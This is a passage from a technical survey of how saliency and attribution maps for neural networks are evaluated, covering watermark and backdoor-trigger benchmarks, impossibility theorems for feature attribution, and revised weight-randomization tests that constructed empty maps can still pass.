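They also gave 200 people a model's predictions, with or without explanations, and asked how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a planted signal, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants had heard about possible spurious signals. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew about the possible signals and had explanations from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

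*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious signals. It proposes a score that can compare all types of explanation on this task.

### A watermark that means something to only one model

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used the same translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs but varied whether it predicted the animal. In the confounded dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced dataset, half of each did, and in the third dataset no image did. They trained 25 networks on each dataset.

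The confounded networks clearly used the watermark to tell dogs from cats. Their area under the ROC curve (50 for guessing, 100 for perfect classification) was 92.3 on confounded test images but 79.0 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three kinds of test image.

The maps hardly showed this difference. Clark and colleagues measured the average absolute score inside the watermark area, divided by the average over the whole image. With the watermark present, this ratio was around 2 whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images. Without it, the ratio was around 1. For integrated gradients, the watermark's presence explained 64% of the variation in the ratio, and the choice of training images explained 2%. For ε-LRP, the figures were 67% and 3%.

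An edge detector and the raw image, neither of which uses a network, gave similar results. The presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation for the edge detector and 51% for the raw image.

The researchers then reversed the color encoding, so that bright pixels had low values and dark pixels high ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet integrated gradients now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present, for both the confounded and balanced networks. The multiplication by the input would explain this, because the bright watermark now had low values.

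High attribution scores on the watermark can be correct even when the watermark is unrelated to the label. A balanced network may subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, in which case its output depends on those pixels. A network that never saw a watermark in training may be thrown off by one, and its performance fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced images. The strongest evidence is therefore the comparison between confounded and balanced networks. Only the confounded networks treated the watermark as a sign of a dog, but the maps barely showed this difference.

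The study did not test the plain gradient, and it used absolute scores, which hide whether the watermark counted for or against "dog".

### Comparisons with a random map

A benchmark score is easier to interpret next to the score of a map that contains no information. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes this comparison on silhouettes of cartoon birds. Each bird has up to six parts, such as a beak, wings and tail, whose shapes determine which of 47 classes it belongs to. The true importance of a part is how far the network's output falls when the part is removed. The training images included birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar image.

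Each method gets two scores. The AUC measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map gets 0.5. The overlap measures how closely the map matches the true distribution of importance, with a maximum of 1.

| Method | AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.932 | 0.293 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.848 | 0.342 |
| RISE | 0.573 | 0.343 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.555 | 0.380 |
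| Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.380 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.378 |

The gradient had the same AUC as a random map, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did only slightly better. All three have passed the weight test in at least one study. LIME and KernelSHAP had much better AUCs, but they hide whole segments of the image, and the segmentation already separates the bird from the background. Their overlap scores were no better than the gradient's, so they found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

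The result for integrated gradients may also depend on the signs of the scores. As on MNIST, the black background gets scores of zero. If half of the bird's scores are negative, these zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and the AUC is about 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues list taking absolute values as a setting only for the gradient.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), an earlier benchmark, reached a similar conclusion with more methods, testing 16 on three kinds of network. Its noisy images contain hidden T-shaped and L-shaped blocks. In one version, both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Neither shape reveals the class by itself, so a correct map has to mark both. For comparison, the benchmark includes four maps that ignore the model: random numbers, two edge detectors and the image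 itself. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform the random map and the edge detectors.

These images are artificial, and a method might do better on photographs. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* creates a known right answer in networks that classify ordinary images. It adds a small trigger pattern to some training images and gives them a false label, so the network learns to produce that label whenever the trigger appears. A good map for such a prediction should mark the trigger.

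The benchmark then replaces the highest-scored pixels with the corresponding pixels from the image before the trigger was added. If the map is right, this restores the original photograph, so the test avoids the strange-looking images that are a problem for deletion tests. Another measure, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map ranks among its top k%. For a random map, this share averages k%. The paper criticizes randomization tests because they change the function being explained, whereas here the network stays the same.

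### When attributions have to add up

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have two mathematical properties that their users often cite as reasons to trust them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the same properties can make them useless for some questions. The properties are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline.
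- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score is the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The question is how the model behaves when one feature changes by up to δ, for example whether a higher income would raise the predicted chance of getting a loan. The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie more than δ away from the input's value for that feature. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

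Two models with a single feature illustrate the argument. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0:

- f₁(x) = x
- f₂(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 1 − 0 = 1 for both. But a small increase in x raises f₁ and lowers f₂, so no one could tell from the score which way the output would move. The gradient, which is 1 for f₁ and −1 for f₂, shows the direction.

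The general proof extends this idea:

1. Choose any behavior near the input and any score.
2. Build a model with that behavior nearby, and bend it further away until its average over the baseline gives the chosen score. Linearity extends this to models with many features.
3. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the input and have the same score.
4. A rule that uses only the score must treat both models alike. If it answers "decreasing" with probability h, it is right about the decreasing model with probability h and about the increasing one with probability 1 − h.

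In the worst case, the two probabilities of being right, known as sensitivity and specificity, therefore add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin without looking at the model.

This result concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier to explain. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at x = 1 more than a quarter of the time.

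They also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks for each dataset. They used the attributions to infer which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On the image datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to guessing.

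In the example above, the score of 1 correctly describes the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, and the theorem doesn't show that it is false. It is a mistake to use the score to predict the effect of a small change, as people do when they read a positive score as advice to increase a feature.

### Small changes and tables of data

The gradient is most reliable for measuring how very small changes to a feature affect a model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, wherever a model's gradient exists, it can always distinguish a feature that matters from one that hardly does, if the change is small enough. In their experiments on tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for this data were simpler, so the slope at one point better predicted the model's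 behavior nearby.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also tested a network with three input features, each on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether this sum is above 0.6:

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

The gradient's overlap with the true importance was 0.980, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients, 0.636 for DeepLIFT, 0.601 for KernelSHAP and 0.560 for LIME. But the benchmark defines true importance as the change in output when a feature falls by one step. The step is so small that this change is almost the gradient itself, so the result mainly confirms that the software and the network behave as expected.

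This task had no random baseline, and the lower scores are less impressive than they look. Where the three features are equal, their importances in a network that followed the formula would be in the ratio 4:2:1. A map that ignored the network and gave each feature one third of the importance would then have an overlap of 0.33 + 0.29 + 0.14 = 0.76, which is higher than integrated gradients' average.

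Other benchmarks define the right answer differently. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses hand-built models and derives the correct scores by formula, normally relative to a baseline of zero. Under that definition, the correct score for f₂ in the example above is 1, which integrated gradients gives, rather than the gradient's −1, which is correct under the one-step definition. A method's rank on a benchmark with known answers therefore depends on whether the benchmark defines correct scores by the effect of small changes or by the difference from a baseline.

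A specific enough question may not need an attribution map. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that one can instead change the features and run the model again. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the models that respond to it, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that the output never changes faster than the input, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

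## Whether revised tests catch the empty maps

Tasks with known answers require specially trained networks, so anyone checking an attribution method on an existing network might prefer to repair the weight randomization test. Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first averages the map over many slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it. The second replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes after all the network's weights are randomized. Both address the finding that noise lowers similarity scores, so they target noisy methods rather than maps built to pass the test.

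### Averaging over altered copies of the image

Let e(x) be the trained network's map for image x, ê(x) the randomized network's map, and ρ a similarity measure. The averaged test computes

q = ρ( (1/N) Σ e(xᵢ), (1/N) Σ ê(xᵢ) ), where xᵢ = x + ηᵢ

Each ηᵢ is a small dose of Gaussian noise. A low q still counts as a good result.

Hedström and colleagues ran this test with SSIM on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They tried N up to 300, but the results changed little beyond 50. Averaging greatly increased the similarity for the gradient and SmoothGrad but barely affected it for guided backpropagation. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explained some of the gradient's advantage, but most of the gap remained.

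In the earlier example of adding noise to a good map, noise with k times the clean maps' variance lowered their correlation from 0.4 to 0.4/(1 + k). If every copy of the image gets fresh noise, averaging 50 maps divides the noise variance by 50, and the correlation becomes 0.4/(1 + k/50). If the noise comes from a hash of the weights, all 50 copies get the same noise and averaging removes none of it.

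| Noise variance k | One map | Average of 50, fresh noise | Average of 50, hash-seeded noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Averaging therefore stops an experimenter from improving a method's score by adding fresh noise, but pure noise still passes because it has no clean map underneath to recover. The average of 50 independent noise maps is another noise map, and its expected rank correlation with a second such average is still zero. For noise distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, averaging flattens the map and raises SSIM slightly, from about 0.002 to 0.06 when the maps are scaled to a root mean square of 1 and C₂ = 0.0009. That is still low enough to pass.

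The other constructed maps pass too. Averaging leaves x ⊙ u, the input times hash-seeded noise, almost unchanged. The switching map still shows edges for an accurate network and noise for a random one, and the class picture still changes whenever the prediction does.

Hedström and colleagues also randomized the layers from the input up instead of from the output down. Accuracy fell to chance after the first layer in both directions, but the maps changed faster from the bottom up. Guided backpropagation maps, which had hardly changed from the top down, changed clearly. Bottom-up randomization is fairer to faithful methods because it destroys the lower-layer features that would otherwise keep the maps similar. The order makes no difference to the constructed maps, since changing any weight gives a new hash and chance accuracy triggers the switch.

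### Measuring the rise in complexity

The second revision needs only two maps per image, one from the trained network and one from a fully randomized network. It sorts each map's scores into B equal-width bins, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i, and computes the entropy of the histogram:

ξ(e) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result is the relative rise in entropy:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. They reason that a random network's output is more disordered than a trained network's, so a faithful map should become more disordered too. A positive q means complexity rose, and zero means it did not change.

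Pure noise gets a score of zero. Uniform noise fills all 100 histogram bins about equally, so its entropy is close to the maximum of ln 100, or 4.61, on both networks. Hash-seeded noise gives the same result because new weights move the scores to different pixels without changing their histogram. Input times noise also scores about zero, since both maps multiply the same image by numbers from the same distribution. These maps fail if the experimenter requires a clear rise in entropy.

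The switching map passes easily. Suppose 90% of the edge map's pixels fall in the lowest bin and the rest spread evenly over the other 99. Its entropy is then

−0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln(99/0.1) ≈ 0.78

The switching map is noise on the random network, with an entropy of 4.61, so q is about 4.9. Hedström and colleagues treat maximum randomness after full randomization as the sign of perfect faithfulness. The switching map reaches that maximum by design, though none of the real methods they tested did.

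A map that goes blank gets the opposite result. If 10% of the pixels survive competition on the trained network, with scores spread the same way, the entropy is again 0.78. With a thousand classes, about 0.2% survive on the random network, which gives an entropy of 0.024 and a q of −0.97. The test therefore rejects competition built from random scores, but it also rejects Gupta and Arora's version, which uses real gradients. A completely blank map would score −1, the worst possible value, although one could defend it as a sign that no class stands out.

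The class picture is harder to predict because q is a ratio. Suppose two equally common classes have pictures with entropies of 1 and 2, and the random network's predictions are unrelated to the trained network's. The four equally likely combinations give q values of 0, 1, −0.5 and 0, which average 0.125, so the map appears to gain complexity even though it only swaps one stored picture for another.

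The complexity test has a more general weakness because a histogram ignores where the scores are. Randomly shuffling the scores in a real method's map across the pixels removes any information about which pixels matter, but it leaves the histogram, and therefore q, unchanged. So whenever a method passes the complexity test, a version of it with shuffled maps passes too.

The test can also reject a correct map. If a linear model's trained weights have about the same histogram as random ones, the gradient map scores zero, just as noise does, even though it correctly describes both the trained and the randomized model.

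Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods and a random map on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks. The random map ranked lower on the complexity test than on the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings ε-LRP, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins. Any method whose complexity falls must rank below the random map. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best in every setting.

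Researchers now use both the old and the new versions of the tests. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies the complexity test to maps of satellite and aerial images. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* still scores its weight test as one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, so pure noise would score almost 1, the maximum.

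### Scoring only what should change

Binder and colleagues suggested two refinements of their own. The first leaves out pixels that the model does not respond to. An experimenter would attribute the activations of an intermediate layer to the input and keep only the pixels with non-zero scores.

This removes the shared zeros that make faithful maps look similar. In the earlier example with half the pixels at zero, it would lower the rank correlation from 0.86 to zero. But the refinement uses one attribution map to evaluate another, and few pixels of a photograph score exactly zero. The lake and grass in Binder and colleagues' example were faint rather than blank, so someone would have to choose a threshold below which a pixel counts as zero.

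Noise still passes when the test discards some pixels, because independent scores stay independent on any subset. The discarded pixels would be more useful for catching noise than the ones the test keeps. In the model f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃, x₃ has no effect on the output, so a faithful map must give it a score of zero, which hash-seeded noise almost never does.

The second refinement builds on Binder and colleagues, who divide a network with skip connections into a part that randomization changes and a part that it doesn't. If a method explains a sum part by part, the experimenter can compute the map of the changing part alone and check whether that map changes.

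This is fairer to a faithful method, but it can also pass a map that the original test correctly failed. One example is the classifier with an irrelevant function g added to every logit, whose logit gradient failed when g's weights stayed fixed. Because those weights are fixed, the gradient of g doesn't change, and the refinement removes it before scoring. The rest of the map does change, so the method passes, even though a user who looks at the full map still sees mostly the gradient of g.

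Both refinements make methods less likely to fail the test unfairly, but they don't make it harder for random or trivial attributions to pass. Binder and colleagues also concede that the refinements are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture, so the test would no longer apply to every network in the same way.

### A random map as a competitor

Another approach is to run an uninformative map through the same evaluation and require the real method to beat it. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) examines how well this works for measures such as pixel flipping. The usual control subtracts a random map's score from the real map's score. A single random map is an unreliable baseline, and averaging over several takes more computing time.

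They propose subtracting the score of the same map with its ranking reversed, so that the most important feature becomes the least important:

gap = q(e) − q(e reversed)

A random ranking is as likely to occur as its reverse, so the gap for noise averages zero. Scoring every possible ranking on two small tables of data confirmed this, with 3,628,800 rankings for the ten-feature table. On that table, the gap put 85% of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original measure did. Subtracting random maps instead required more than six of them to do as well. On Fashion MNIST, using the reversed map raised the reliability score of pixel flipping from 0.579 to 0.801 but made almost no difference to two measures of whether a map highlights the right object.

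The same fix can't work for the weight test. Reversing the maps from both networks leaves their rank correlation unchanged, so the gap would be zero for every method.

*GNN-VIEW* uses controls that do suit the weight test. It randomizes the weather model with five seeds, then compares the random models' maps with the trained model's map and with each other. It also measures how closely each map resembles the input. For x ⊙ u, the trained network is one more source of random numbers, so the trained and random networks give the same results in every comparison. A real method can partly match this pattern, as integrated gradients did on MNIST. In that case, resemblance to the input is the more useful comparison.

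*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently meaningful brain activity from the standard analysis. The paper draws an explicit parallel with the saliency maps of random networks. Its test has three steps:

1. Choose a statistic T for how well an explanation fits its network. For attribution maps, T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of altering the input.
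2. Compute T for the trained network and for B randomized copies, explaining each copy with the same method.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of copies whose T is at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of movie reviews far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 re-initialized copies.

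Pure noise fits a trained network no better than a random one, so it gets a p below 0.05 at most one time in twenty. The switching map's edges, however, may well match how altering the image affects a trained network, while its noise matches nothing on the random copies. The map would then get the smallest possible p. It isn't a "dead salmon" in the paper's sense, because it returns no plausible explanation for a random network.

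Comparing the switching map with a stronger baseline, an edge detector, shows that the map is empty. On the trained network, the two outputs are identical, so the map can't outperform the edge detector. For the class picture, the matching baseline would be the average training image for each class.

Research on sparse autoencoders shows how much the choice of baseline matters. These tools rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed random. A version whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.87 for interpretability, while the trained one scored 0.90. For editing the model's answers, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. Versions with completely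 fixed directions did worse, with editing scores of 0.57 to 0.62. The baseline that nearly matched the trained autoencoders could therefore still learn a good deal, and a purely random one would have made them look better.

### Testing the tests

Researchers can also test the evaluation measures. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) built a tool for this, MetaQuantus, described in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. It checks whether a measure's scores hardly change when a tiny alteration to the image or the weights leaves the prediction the same, and whether they change a lot when a large alteration overturns the prediction.

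MetaQuantus checks each of the two demands by comparing the distributions of scores and by comparing rankings, then averages the four results. A perfect measure would get 1. On ImageNet, the weight randomization test got 0.697, almost the same as pixel flipping at 0.698. Another measure of faithfulness got 0.480.

Hedström and colleagues later tested their two revisions with the same procedure, using four combinations of network and dataset, each with four sets of attribution methods. One revision beat the original test in all 16 cases, though sometimes only by 0.651 to 0.650.

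These figures concern reliability, and Hedström, Bommer and colleagues warn that a reliable measure need not be valid. Their demands have the same form as the randomization tests, so an empty measure can meet them too. Consider one that ignores the attribution map and returns the network's probability for its original prediction, plus a tiny fixed bonus for each attribution method:

- After a small alteration, the methods keep the same ranking, which earns 1.
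- The distributions are also similar. MetaQuantus scores this with the average p-value of a statistical test, which is about 0.5 when the changes are random.
- After a large alteration, the probability almost always falls, which earns nearly 1 on both remaining checks.

The average is about 0.87, higher than any measure achieved on ImageNet.

Diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, comes closer to testing validity. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends it from attribution maps to explanations in words, using models edited so that the right explanation is known. Ranking maps by low similarity in the weight-randomization test would have poor diagnosticity, because it ranks noise above faithful maps that keep some of their shape when the weights are randomized.

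Empty maps can also pass removal tests. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outperformed leading methods on existing faithfulness measures. Adding a removal test to a randomization test therefore does not guarantee that empty maps will be caught.

### Which combinations exclude which maps

The switching map and the class picture are the same for any two networks that make the same accurate predictions, and testing on random networks doesn't reveal this main weakness. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across a set of models that perform about equally well, without needing to know the right answers. It treats a near-zero value of one of its diagnostics as a sign that the explanation method may be hiding real differences between the models. Hash-seeded noise has the opposite fault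 of giving every model a different map, so the comparison is most useful when the experimenter knows what each model relies on.

The last column of the table assumes two such networks, one that recognizes wolves by the face and one that recognizes them by the snow. A method passes if its map marks the region that each network uses. The null-network column uses the significance test above, with signed scores and effects measured on the network's probabilities.

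| Map | Original weight test | Averaged test | Clear rise in complexity | Null networks | Two known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh or hash-seeded noise | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Input times noise | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Random scores that go blank | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Gradient of a re-initialized irrelevant function | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
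| Real map with shuffled pixels | pass | pass | may pass | fail | fail |
| Class picture | pass | pass | may pass | may pass | fail |
| Switching map | pass | pass | pass | may pass | fail |

For one image on VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights, the original cascading test needs 17 maps. Averaging over 50 copies raises the number to 850 and still excludes none of the maps in the table. The complexity test needs two maps and excludes those in the first four rows, but it also rejects real methods whose maps become simpler, and there is no agreed threshold for a "clear" rise in complexity.

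The null-network test with 20 random copies takes 21 maps, plus 21 × 31 = 651 runs if the experimenter measures the effect of hiding 30 regions on each network. It needs no retraining, and adding an edge detector and a class picture as competitors takes only a few more calculations on the trained network. The test and these competitors together exclude every map in the table, but a designer could replace the edge detector with a picture that nobody thought to include as a competitor.

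The two-cue test excludes all the empty maps without anyone having to guess how such a map might pass. It also takes the most work, because someone has to train the two networks and confirm what each one relies on. The result applies directly only to those networks.
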